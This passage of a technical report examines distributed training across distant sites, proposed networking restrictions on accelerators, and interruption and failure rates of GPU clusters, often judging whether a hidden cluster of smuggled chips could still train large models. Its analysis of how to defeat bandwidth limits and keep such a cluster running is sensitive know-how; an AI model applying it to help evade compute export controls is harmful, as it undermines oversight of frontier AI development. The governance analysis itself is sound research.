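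Other researchers have had mixed results. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested only the overlap between training and communication, without the rest of the method, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Training diverged (the loss spiked and the run failed) after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings from the original work. The researchers think that synchronizing in pieces keeps the full method stable. They also had to write to the original developers for details because nobody had released the code. In another outside test, by Acker and colleagues in 2025, a variant of DiLoCo produced worse models than ordinary training. The method probably takes some skill to use, and most of the favorable comparisons come from the company that invented it.

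### Training across distant sites

Both of these versions still make fast groups wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes this requirement. Each group sends pieces of its model to a central program running on ordinary processors, which can update the shared model with whatever has arrived, so a group that breaks down does not stop the others. In a simulation of 1.2 million accelerators, each interrupted once a year on average, eight independent groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could continue without its failed parts. The physical experiments used only thousands of accelerators.

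Google's team tested the method over real distances with a 12-billion-parameter model at eight sites across the United States. Each step took about as long as when all eight groups shared a data center. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The researchers admit that this comparison is somewhat contrived, because they had not reserved extra bandwidth, which a company planning such a run would do. For a 5-billion-parameter model at eight sites, with one second of computing per step, they calculate that ordinary training needs 198 gigabits per second to keep its accelerators busy 95% of the time, while their method needs 3.3 gigabits per second, or 0.84 with four-bit numbers.

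The team's quality comparisons come from other runs. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with eight copies averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary training. Smaller models also did slightly worse on vision. The team describes the two methods as matching, which seems fair for text but slightly overstated for vision. But when the team trained a 2-billion-parameter model for longer, on 1.3 trillion tokens (fifty times as many as in the basic test), eight copies beat ordinary training on both text and vision.

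*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* also reports a rare test of mixed accelerators, which is relevant to anyone who buys chips in small, mismatched batches. The team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups each of two kinds of Google's TPU accelerators. The slowest groups ran 18% behind the fastest, and the team added another 10% of artificial variation. When every update waited for all eight groups, the hardware did useful work 84% of the time. Updating as soon as any group was ready raised this to 100%, but the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. A short grace period for the slower groups brought the score back to 37.0 without losing any time.

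This is encouraging for mixed stockpiles, but 18% is a small difference. A B200 is in theory about seven times as fast as an A100, so a group of A100s would contribute little to a run with B200s.

### Covenant-72B

The largest model in these experiments is Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens with volunteers who could join and leave during the run. Each participant needed at least eight B200s. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each update, with a maximum of 20. Twenty participants with eight B200s each have about 400 H100-equivalents in total.

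Participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then exchanged updates. To save bandwidth, the software divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block, using two bits for each value. It saved whatever it had not sent and added it to the next update. This correction is probably important, because Google's team found that rounding every value to two bits without it raised the loss by 32%. The compression cut traffic by a factor of 146.

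Lidin and colleagues report that each exchange took 70 seconds over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The accelerators therefore spent 94.5% of their time training. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter run over the internet, the figure was 82%.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the amount of data. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 gigabytes. Downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, and uploading one at 110 megabits per second would take over two minutes. Perhaps the limits applied to each accelerator separately, or the speeds should be in megabytes per second. If the connections were as slow as stated, the participants would have spent only about 60% of their time training, which is still workable.

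The 94.5% also counts the whole 20-minute window as computing, whether or not the accelerators were busy. Judging by the number of tokens, and assuming eight B200s per participant, each B200 performed about 530 trillion operations per second. That is roughly a quarter of its theoretical 16-bit speed, well below the 40% that a good cluster achieves.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters, LLM360 K2 and Meta's Llama 2, scored 65.5% and 65.6%. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a text, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and the others scored 82.9% and 84.3%. The three models had different training data, and Llama 2 had nearly twice as much of it, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the network, but it does make a large loss of quality unlikely.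 A poor result was possible, since Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet, scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what random guessing would get.

The run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, some 400 times fewer than the largest training run of 2024, based on Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures. Much of this gap is because few accelerators took part. The participants would have needed 80 to 120 days of continuous running to complete the run, depending on how long the exchanges actually took. At that rate, they would have passed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than nine months.

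### Costs that remain

Low-communication training still needs fast connections within each group of chips, because each group must hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of Covenant-72B takes about 1.2 terabytes. Eight B200s have 1.5 terabytes of memory, so one server was enough for each copy. Eight H100s have only 0.64 terabytes, so anyone using them would have needed to connect at least two servers over a fast network or move much of the training state to ordinary memory.

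The 400-billion-parameter model from the memory calculation needs more than 100 H100s per copy, so someone with a thousand H100s could form at most nine groups, each with its own switches and fast network cards. Mixture-of-experts models make this harder because the heavy traffic between experts has to stay within a group. Google's team got good results for two such models, but the larger one used only 3.8 billion parameters per token.

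DiLoCo also needs extra memory to store the last shared parameters and the outer momentum. Douillard and colleagues calculate that these add two-thirds to the memory used for parameters and Adam's averages. If the software keeps most of this extra data in ordinary memory and loads only the layers it is about to synchronize, the increase in the chips' own memory use is about 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

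An alternative is to split one copy of the model across several sites by pipeline parallelism, so that no site has to hold all of it. *Agora* (2026), a design for this kind of training among many contributors, uses a central service to assign the stages. If contributors chose their own, some stages would have too little capacity, and the whole run can go only as fast as its slowest stage.

The number of copies is the other main cost. Google's team found that the differences Δ*ₘ* from separate copies are almost at right angles to each other. If each has length *R*, the length of their average is about

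*R* / √*M*

With 16 copies, the update shrinks to a quarter of its original length. The team compensated by averaging lengths and directions separately. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16 copies, this raised the average vision score from 28.2 to 33.6, still below the 37.6 reached with eight copies. Text scores barely differed between eight and 16 copies. Larger models trained for longer would probably lose less, as they did in the other experiments, but nobody has tested this with dozens or hundreds of copies.

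Long runs also need people who can respond when something looks wrong. Partway through their run, Lidin and colleagues had to extend the training schedule because fewer participants had joined than expected. Later the loss stopped improving, and they had to reduce the size of the outer updates.

### The dispute over networking restrictions

Some governance proposals would restrict the connections between accelerators so that the chips could still do ordinary work but could not be combined for the largest training runs. Ansari reviews several in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. It would limit communication between chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group, called a pod. No existing chip has such a limit, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative,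 though external limits on cluster size could come sooner.

Ramiah and colleagues, whom Ansari quotes, call the long-term value of these restrictions "increasingly questionable" because distributed training is improving so fast. They do support other controls, such as the "Global Compute Pause Button" they propose. Ansari supports their point by citing startups that had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and Covenant-72B is seven times larger. DeepSeek-V3 also supports the skeptics, because DeepSeek trained this leading model on H800s, whose connections were already restricted.

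Still, every low-communication experiment here relied on fast connections within each group. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth limit would prevent frontier training while allowing other uses. A rough calculation can use the earlier example of 1,024 H100s training a 30-billion-parameter model, with a limit of 1 gigabyte per second for each accelerator and one eight-accelerator server per pod. An all-reduce would take 15 seconds, against 1.8 seconds of computing, so ordinary training would run at about 11% of full speed.

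If the servers synchronized every 30 steps instead, they would run at about 78% of full speed. But there would be 128 copies of the model, more than six times as many as in any of these experiments, and the loss of quality could be severe. If a pod could have 128 accelerators, there would be only eight copies, and the loss would probably be modest. The size of the pod may therefore matter more than the bandwidth limit outside it.

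## How often large training runs are interrupted

Even with an adequate network, a cluster loses time whenever a fault stops the run. Several companies have published logs of these interruptions. Their clusters differ greatly in size and their logs in length, so the fairest comparison is interruptions per GPU-year (one GPU running for one year).

This conversion only works if the rate per GPU stays about the same as a cluster grows. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, using 11 months of data from two Meta research clusters with about 24,000 A100s. For jobs on 4 to 512 servers, the mean time between failures (MTBF) was roughly inversely proportional to the number of GPUs, as the simple MTBF formula predicts.

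### Llama 3

The best-known log comes from Meta's training of its 405-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 466 interruptions over 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for reasons such as firmware upgrades or changes to the training data, and 419 were unexpected. That makes

419 / (16,384 × 54/365) ≈ 0.17 per GPU-year

At this rate, each GPU would cause or suffer an interruption about once in six years, but the whole cluster had one every 3.1 hours. Dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones, gives 2.78 hours, which other writers often wrongly describe as the time between hardware failures.

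Meta's table of causes lists faulty GPUs as the cause of 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, which is 35.3%, but gives their share as 30.1%. The count is probably correct, because the counts add up to 419 while the percentages add up to only 95%. If so, GPUs and their memory account for 64% of unexpected interruptions instead of the 58.7% in Meta's text. HBM caused 72 interruptions and software bugs caused 54.

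Even so, the run made progress more than 90% of the time. Automated systems handled nearly all the interruptions, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

### Later runs and other companies

Meta's newer runs have fewer interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about 0.1 per GPU-year at eight GPUs per server. The job's effective training time was 95 to 97%.

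HBM caused the most interruptions, 155 of the 678, but at a slightly lower rate than in the Llama 3 run, where it caused about 0.03 per GPU-year. Interruptions from faulty GPU processors fell much further, from about 0.06 to 0.01 per GPU-year. Meta attributes this drop to fixes for particular faults and to aggressively removing malfunctioning GPUs. An operator without resupply could also remove suspect GPUs, but would have nothing to replace them with.

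ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, had similar results. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two runs on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs of the H100's generation. A three-month run had 175 incidents, including 20 deliberate restarts to change the code or data. The other 155 come to about 0.06 per GPU-year. A one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model had 94 incidents, excluding deliberate restarts, or 0.12 per GPU-year if it used the whole cluster. These figures may be slightly low, because they cover only incidents that ByteDance's recovery system resolved.

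Lablup's log covers the 504 B200s that trained Solar Open, the cluster closest in size to a plausible hidden one. It records 17 failure events in 55 days, or 0.22 per GPU-year. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.36, so the log is not evidence that B200s fail more often than H100s. Lablup also counted 23 runs that ended abnormally in 1,294 hours of training, or one every 56 hours. This is about 0.32 per GPU-year for the 480 GPUs in use at a time, but it includes runs that operators stopped.

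Over 73 days, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs. This overstates how concentrated the hardware faults were, because operators often excluded those servers deliberately over worries about their speed. But of the ten GPU failures that Lablup could trace to a specific server and time, three occurred on one server and two on another. The operator of a similar cluster might avoid many interruptions by giving up 3% of its servers.

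Training on new hardware can be interrupted much more often. *SIGMA* (2025), from Microsoft Research, describes a cluster of more than 1,600 recently introduced accelerators that had 5.5 disruptions a day at first. Many jobs failed within 20 minutes because some servers already had faults when the jobs began. After Microsoft started testing servers before using them and automated its repairs, one run on 2,048 accelerators lasted over 79 hours without a disruption. Training of Meta's OPT-175B, an earlier language model, was interrupted more than 40 times in two weeks on 992 A100s, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024).

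| Run or cluster | Accelerators | Period | Interruptions per GPU-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 3 months | 0.06 |
| Meta, recent large job | About 32,000 | About 10 weeks (implied) | 0.10 |
| Meta research cluster RSC-2 | About 8,000 | 11 months | 0.11 |
| ByteDance, mixture of experts | 9,600 | 1 month | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 54 days | 0.17 |
| Solar Open | 504 | 55 days | 0.22 |
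| Meta research cluster RSC-1 | About 16,000 | 11 months | 0.30 |
| OPT-175B | 992 | 2 weeks | Over 1.0 |
| Microsoft, new accelerators | Over 1,600 | Early months | Up to 1.3 |

The companies don't all count the same things. Meta's research figures exclude ordinary software crashes, for example, while its Llama 3 figure includes them. Rates also change over time. Kokolis and colleagues found that the rate on RSC-1 varied between about 0.1 and 0.8 per GPU-year, as a driver bug came and went and a handful of servers developed bad network links. A log of a few weeks could easily cover only a cluster's best or worst period.

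A cluster of smuggled chips would probably start near the bottom of the table, because its operators would have hardware of uncertain history and no vendor to call. A training run on a thousand accelerators would then stop about every seven hours, compared with every three or four days if the cluster were as reliable as the one in Meta's recent job.

None of these figures measures how often hardware fails permanently, and software caused some of the interruptions. In one month of ByteDance's larger jobs, mistakes in users' own code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory access errors, which can look like faulty GPU memory.

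### How often to save a checkpoint

The time lost to interruptions depends partly on how often the cluster saves a checkpoint. Let *C* be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, *T* the time between checkpoints, *M* the cluster's MTBF and *R* the time needed to restart. The share of time lost is then approximately

*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*) + *R*/*M*

Saving less often reduces the *C*/*T* term, but each failure then destroys more work, half an interval on average. The total is smallest when

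*T* = √(2*CM*)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly formula. It assumes that failures arrive at random and that saving takes much less time than the MTBF.

At the Llama 3 failure rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs has a mean time between failures of about five hours. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is 25 minutes. Saving checkpoints and redoing lost work then each take about 4% of the time, and ten-minute restarts take another 3%, for a total of roughly 11%. With 1,000 GPUs, the mean time between failures is about 51 hours, and the total falls to 3%.

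Training loses little extra time if the checkpoint interval is not the ideal one. For most of its run, Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint every 133 minutes, when the formula recommends 45. This raised the share of time spent on saving and lost work from about 1.3% to 2.2%. ByteDance saved a checkpoint after every step, which slowed training by less than 1% because its software copied the data into the memory of other servers while training continued.

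Restart time can matter more than the number of interruptions. On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes. The median downtime was 1.9 hours when automatic retries worked and 3.3 hours when people had to restart the run, with a maximum of 53 hours. Some of the longest delays came at night or on weekends. Automatic retries succeeded in only four of 12 sequences, and one sequence failed 30 times in a row. In another case, technicians replaced hardware but nobody renewed the GPU licenses, which kept servers out of the pool for hours.

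The table gives the effective training time for a thousand accelerators that take five minutes to save a checkpoint. Because some of the restarts are long, it uses a version of the formula that counts only running time toward the MTBF:

*e* ≈ (1 − √(2*C*/*M*)) × *M* / (*M* + *R*)

| Interruptions per GPU-year | 10-minute restart | 6-hour restart | 2-day restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (Meta's recent job) | 95% | 90% | 62% |
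| 0.17 (Llama 3) | 94% | 84% | 49% |
| 1.3 (Microsoft's early months) | 82% | 45% | 10% |

A hidden cluster of a thousand accelerators can tolerate frequent faults or slow restarts, but not both. At the Llama 3 rate of interruptions, each restart would have to take more than three months to cut effective training time to 2%. Interruptions are therefore unlikely to stop such a cluster unless its operators can't diagnose the faults at all.

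### Training that continues through failures

Very large clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the network connections between GPUs took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. They put the full restart at ten minutes and expect 100,000 GPUs to have a failure every 18 minutes, which would leave only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for productive work.

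Their solution was to divide 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group stops. The others keep training, and the repaired group later copies the current model from one of them. To rejoin, it contributes a gradient of zero for one step, which leaves every group with the same parameters. The researchers assume that each failure stops the whole cluster for three minutes, leaves 11 of the 12 groups running for another seven, and is then over until the next one:

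(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The paper prints 11/18 where the formula needs 11/12, but its result of 80% is right.

Both percentages are calculations. The researchers had 98,000 GPUs for only one short test, in which they shut down one group on purpose. The whole cluster stalled for about three minutes when the group stopped and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, nearly five minutes in total. The three-minute figure used in the calculation seems to rely on two software fixes that the team had not yet tested at that scale. With the measured stalls, the result would be about 72%.

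The paper's failure rate, one every 18 minutes, is also questionable. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, 12,500 servers would have 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. The paper calls the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, and doesn't show where it comes from. It may come from Meta's older A100 clusters. One of them, RSC-1, had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, which would mean one every 17.7 minutes for 12,500 servers. A network that spans several buildings could also cause extra failures. If 50 minutes is closer to the truth, ordinary training would be productive 80% of the time and the new method would raise this to 93%.

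According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's system similarly continues training with fewer chips after a local failure. This loses tens of seconds, whereas the system previously waited ten minutes or more for replacement machines. Training then runs at about 97% of full speed until the failed section recovers. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% productive time overall for the Gemini 2.5 run, which used several groups of 8,960 chips, and 97% for the smaller Gemini 1.0 run.

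These methods would help a cluster of a thousand accelerators keep training as its stockpile shrinks, though it doesn't need them to save time. Lablup's training job required exactly 60 of 63 servers and could not start when fewer were available. A cluster without resupply will eventually drop below any fixed number. If each of 125 servers holds its own copy of the model and the run can continue with fewer copies, losing one server reduces capacity by only 0.8%.

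Changing the number of copies during training doesn't seem to harm the model. Salpekar and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 256 H100s and repeatedly shut down up to three groups at once, sometimes for thousands of steps. Training fluctuated during the failures, but the final results were about the same as without them. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports the same for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with simulated failures, even though recovered groups rejoined with out-of-date parameters.

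### Silent data corruption

Some hardware faults don't stop a run. In silent data corruption, a chip calculates a wrong answer and reports no error. The all-reduce then mixes the wrong gradient into every copy of the model, which makes it hard to tell which server produced the error.

Meta estimated in 2025 that about one device in a thousand has such a fault. At that rate, the 32,000-GPU job should have had about 32 faulty GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues traced its 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers. Earlier testing may have removed most of the bad chips, or some may have gone unnoticed. Google expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two at the scale of its first Gemini models, according to *Gemini* (2023).

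*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) examines how silent data corruption affects Llama-type models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults produced invalid numbers that spread through the calculation, some caused a brief spike in the loss, and others caused the parameters to diverge permanently. The largest errors are not always the most harmful. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage.

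Software can limit the harm. Altenbernd and Wiesner's method checks for suspicious updates and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. With the defense in *TrainSDC*, models converged at fault rates that made unprotected training diverge.

Finding the faulty chip is harder. Each investigation took Salpekar and colleagues between several hours and several days. In one case, the only visible sign was that 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion, had jumped to enormous values. ByteDance once spent more than eight hours on stress tests to locate the machines responsible for an error. It also found that Nvidia's own diagnostic tool catches only 70% of these faults.

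The companies therefore run identical calculations on the same or different servers and look for results that don't match. This works only if the software gives exactly the same answer every time. Even then, a fault may appear only with certain data, at certain temperatures, or after months of use. Meta runs one set of tests on its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days.

Seven bad servers are about 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 in Meta's job, so replacing them takes few spare parts once somebody has found them. A small cluster has fewer servers to check, but probably also fewer people who know how to check them. If they don't notice the fault, they could lose weeks of training, and the effective training time in the logs would not reflect the loss.

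### Slow servers

A server can also work correctly but slowly, and the others then have to wait for it at every step. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), 42.5% of the jobs on a large production cluster had this problem, and it wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. About 1% of jobs lost at least 45% of their GPU-hours.

According to Lablup's summary of the study, most of the delays came from uneven division of the work and pauses in the software rather than from hardware. In jobs that ran more than three times slower than they should have, though, fewer than 3% of the workers (the processes that share the job) were responsible, and they were usually slow at computing rather than communicating. The researchers suspect faulty or badly configured servers in these cases.

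Standard tests tend to miss these slow servers because they check only whether a machine works. *Guard* (2026) describes a system that watches for slow servers during training and tests each server before it joins a job. The system reduced the variation in step time between runs from 20% to 1% and raised the share of their theoretical speed that the GPUs achieved by a factor of up to 1.7. Lablup's operators had no measurements of individual steps, so they noticed slow servers only when they compared whole sessions.

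ByteDance's system often removes a whole group of about eight servers and tests them later, rather than first identifying the one or two that are usually at fault. This temporarily takes away less than 1% of capacity for a company with 1,200 servers, but 6% for a cluster of 125. The tests can also cause problems. Nvidia's diagnostic tool once removed a limit that ByteDance had set on its GPUs' clock speed, which unexpectedly made them run slower.

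In ordinary synchronized training, even a holder who can't replace a slow server is usually better off removing it. If one of 125 servers runs at 90% of normal speed, the whole cluster runs at 90%, which is as bad as losing 12 servers. Removing the slow one leaves 124 at full speed.

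## How many accelerators fail for good over several years

Companies that publish interruption logs seldom report how many GPUs they had to replace afterward. Operators of some public supercomputers do, and their counts give the annual rate of permanent failure directly:

rate = accelerators replaced / (accelerators in service × years)

On Delta and Blue Waters, two supercomputers at the University of Illinois, under 1% of accelerators failed for good each year. On Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, a faulty component made the rate far higher.

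### Resets and replacements on A100s and H100s

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes error logs from Delta, which has 448 A100s and 608 H100s. The logs cover 895 days of normal operation for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s. The paper counts about 16,600 serious errors over those periods, during which the operators replaced six GPUs.

| Event | A100s | H100s | Usual remedy |
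|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid memory access | 8,863 | 1,737 | Rerun the job or fix the program |
| Helper processor stops responding | 3,857 | 3 | Reset the GPU or reboot the server |
| NVLink error | 1,922 | 0 | Reset or reboot, if the job fails |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 34 | 24 | Reset, which swaps in spare memory |
| GPU loses contact with its server | 10 | 0 | Reset or repair by a technician |
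| GPU replaced | 4 | 2 | None |

Invalid memory accesses often come from bugs in users' own programs. The A100 has a helper processor that takes over some of the driver's work, and when it stopped responding, the GPU was almost always unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the server. Only 43 of the 80 jobs that encountered an NVLink error failed. When a GPU loses contact with its server, the cause is often a loose connection, which a technician may be able to fix without replacing the GPU.

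The H100s had almost none of these hardware errors. Cui and colleagues credit newer drivers and the design of Delta's GH200 modules, each of which combines an H100 with an Nvidia CPU. H100s on ordinary eight-GPU baseboards might not do as well.

The replacement rates are

A100: 4 / (448 × 895/365) ≈ 0.4% a year

H100: 2 / (608 × 146/365) ≈ 0.8% a year

With so few replacements, the true rate could plausibly be 0.1 to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1 to 3% for the H100s. The difference between the two models is therefore weak evidence that one fails more often.

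Delta's GPUs also ran under easier conditions than they would in a hidden cluster. Liquid cooling kept their average temperature at about 40°C, and they were in use only 40 to 50% of the time, whereas a training run keeps GPUs busy around the clock. The figures also exclude the testing period before Delta opened to users, when errors were about ten times as frequent and the operators replaced an unstated amount of hardware.

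### Spare memory rows

Both H100s that Delta's operators replaced had memory faults. Accelerators correct a single wrong bit automatically, but they usually can't correct two wrong bits together. When that happens, the GPU marks the faulty row of memory and permanently replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Until then, the driver can stop using the affected page and end only the job that was using it. NVIDIA lists the same features for its newer Blackwell chips, which include the B200.

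The A100 and H100 both allow up to 512 of these substitutions. All 34 worked on Delta's A100s, while on the H100s 16 worked and eight failed. Cui and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of spare rows, and point out that the limit stayed at 512 while memory per GPU grew from 40 to 96 gigabytes.

But all the H100s combined had only 24 uncorrectable errors, so no GPU can have used up 512 spare rows during the study. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that a substitution fails when the spare rows for one memory bank run out. This makes a general shortage of spares less likely than a few GPUs with many defects in one bank.

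A GPU without a usable spare row may still be usable. In most cases where row replacement failed, the GPU still contained the error by ending the affected job and avoiding the bad page. Including successful row replacements, the H100s limited the damage from uncorrectable errors 92% of the time. An operator with no replacement GPUs would probably keep using such a GPU, at least for less important work. However, every H100 job known to have encountered an uncorrectable error failed, so a GPU that produces one every few days would slow a large training run more than it helped.

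In the final version of the study, an A100 has an uncorrectable memory error about once every 32 years and an H100 about once every ten. Most of the gap comes from the H100's larger memory, since its average time between errors per gigabyte is only 24% shorter. The final version describes memory as the weak point of the H100, while the earlier version reported that GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU. These findings differ mostly because the earlier data ended in May 2024, before the H100s were in normal service.

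*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers a much larger sample of 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers, including Delta. It compares error rates rather than replacements, and Delta's figures show that replacement rates can't be inferred from error rates.

### Spares for GPUs that will come back

Even with few permanent failures, a cluster needs some spare GPUs to fill in during resets. On Delta, servers with A100s were available 99.4% of the time on average and servers with H100s 99.3%, a loss of nine or ten minutes a day. Servicing a failed server took an average of 0.9 hours for the A100s and 2.2 hours for the H100s. One H100 server was out of use for 19 hours because of an error that required only a reset.

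Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that could run only when 608 H100s were all working. To keep it running 99.9% of the time, the operators would need 31 extra GPUs, or 5% more. If they could restore a server in five minutes, 2% would be enough. The earlier version of the study gave a range of 5 to 20%.

At 0.8% a year, about ten of the same 608 GPUs would fail permanently over two years. A holder who set aside 5% as spares for resets could therefore cover permanent failures too, at least at first. A run that can continue with fewer copies of the model would need fewer spares, or none.

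### Eight years of Blue Waters

Delta's records are too short to show what happens to old GPUs. Blue Waters ran 4,228 of Nvidia's K20X GPUs, a 2012 model, for more than eight years. According to Bode, King and colleagues, in *Blue Waters System and Component Reliability*, the operators replaced 123 of them:

123 / (4,228 × 8) ≈ 0.4% a year

This is the same rate as for Delta's A100s, although the chips are four generations apart. Nearly a third of the GPU faults required a replacement, and a reboot fixed the others.

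Faults became more frequent as the GPUs aged, then leveled off from 2018 to 2021. They did not decline in 2020, when users began running much less work on the GPUs, so Bode and colleagues attribute the increase to age rather than use. If that is right, GPUs held in reserve inside running servers would age about as fast as those in use.

Replacement counts can also overstate permanent failures. When a server failed in the early years, Cray, the manufacturer, immediately replaced its main processor. Later tests showed that most of the removed processors worked, and Bode and colleagues could confirm only 140 of the 1,525 faults blamed on processors. Some of the replaced GPUs may also have worked, though probably fewer.

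By the end, Cray hadn't built this type of machine for over five years and no longer stocked parts for it, so the operators, like the holder of a smuggled stockpile, had to find spares elsewhere. They took them from complete racks that other customers had retired, and they expected these spares to last several more years.

### Titan

Titan had 18,688 K20X GPUs, more than four times as many as Blue Waters, and ran from late 2012 until August 2019. To pass its final tests, it had to complete 95% of the jobs in a 14-day series, but it completed only 92 to 93%, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*.

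The GPUs then worked well for more than two years. In 2015 their failures rose sharply, and Oak Ridge eventually decided to replace about half of them, according to *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on Titan*.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, analyzed the service records of individual GPUs in the Titan supercomputer. Of 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, 4,220 (22%) failed. Of the failed GPUs, 3,093 had an uncorrectable memory error and 1,127 lost contact with their server. According to Min and colleagues, earlier research had found that both problems typically indicate a failing resistor on the GPU's circuit board, so many of Titan's apparent memory faults probably had little to do with the memory chips. Failures were most common about three and a half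 years after installation.

The other 15,099 GPUs had not failed when they left service, partly because Oak Ridge removed many of them early. Without the replacements, more than 22% would have failed. More than 10,000 newer boards went into Titan from 2016 on, and only a few failed before it shut down. But they ran for at most three and a half years, so most never reached the age at which the old boards had failed in large numbers.

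### Heat and position

In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100,000 GPU-years of service and found that GPU reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. Each Titan cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, and cold air entered at the bottom. GPUs in the bottom cage, where the air was coolest, lasted longer than those in the top cage, as the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes.

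Failure rates also differed between cabinets. Min and colleagues found a clearer pattern when they arranged the columns of cabinets by network connection instead of by position on the floor. This may be because large jobs ran on connected cabinets, giving those cabinets similar workloads.

The GPUs' surroundings seem to have mattered a great deal. Blue Waters' operators replaced fewer than 3% of its GPUs in eight years, though most came from the same manufacturing batch as Titan's. Titan's may have failed more often because they ran hotter. If so, accelerators that would last for years in a good data center could fail in an improvised one.

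### Why 30% a year is probably too high

One economic model of computing hardware uses Titan to justify a failure rate of about 30% a year, which is hard to reconcile with Titan's records. At a constant 30% a year, half of the GPUs would fail within two years and 92% within seven. But most of Titan's original GPUs had not failed when they left service, and the 4,220 failures in 100,000 GPU-years come to about 4% a year.

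The higher figure may include GPUs that Oak Ridge replaced as a precaution. Replacing half of a machine's GPUs over two years would appear as a 29% annual loss, whether or not they had failed. The figure may also cover only the oldest boards during the worst period, when the rate was well above 4%. But even if all 4,220 failures had occurred within two years, the loss across the whole machine would have been only about 11% a year.

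The Titan figures mainly reflect one defective resistor. Newer accelerators don't necessarily have that weakness, and even Titan's replacement boards had few failures. But an H100 can draw about three times as much power as a K20X, and its stacked memory packs more into a small space, both of which are reasons to expect faults that Titan's GPUs didn't have. Titan is a better example of what a defect shared by a whole batch can do than of how often GPUs fail in general.

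Oak Ridge also found that replacing half of the bad GPUs did little to help large jobs, because each still included many of the old ones. It changed its scheduling software to give large jobs more of the reliable GPUs. In a simulation, this increased the hours that large jobs spent on reliable GPUs by 33%. A holder of mixed chips could similarly keep a suspect batch out of the main training run.

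### What interruption logs can add

Kokolis and colleagues recorded over 150 million A100 GPU-hours in 11 months on Meta's two research clusters, or about 17,000 GPU-years, compared with 1,100 for Delta's A100s. But they counted failures that stopped jobs, without identifying which GPUs needed replacement.

The failure rates for the two clusters, 0.30 and 0.11 per GPU-year, imply these times between failures.

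| GPUs in the job | MTBF on RSC-1 | MTBF on RSC-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 months | 14 months |
| 1,024 | 29 hours | 3 days |
| 4,096 | 7 hours | 19 hours |

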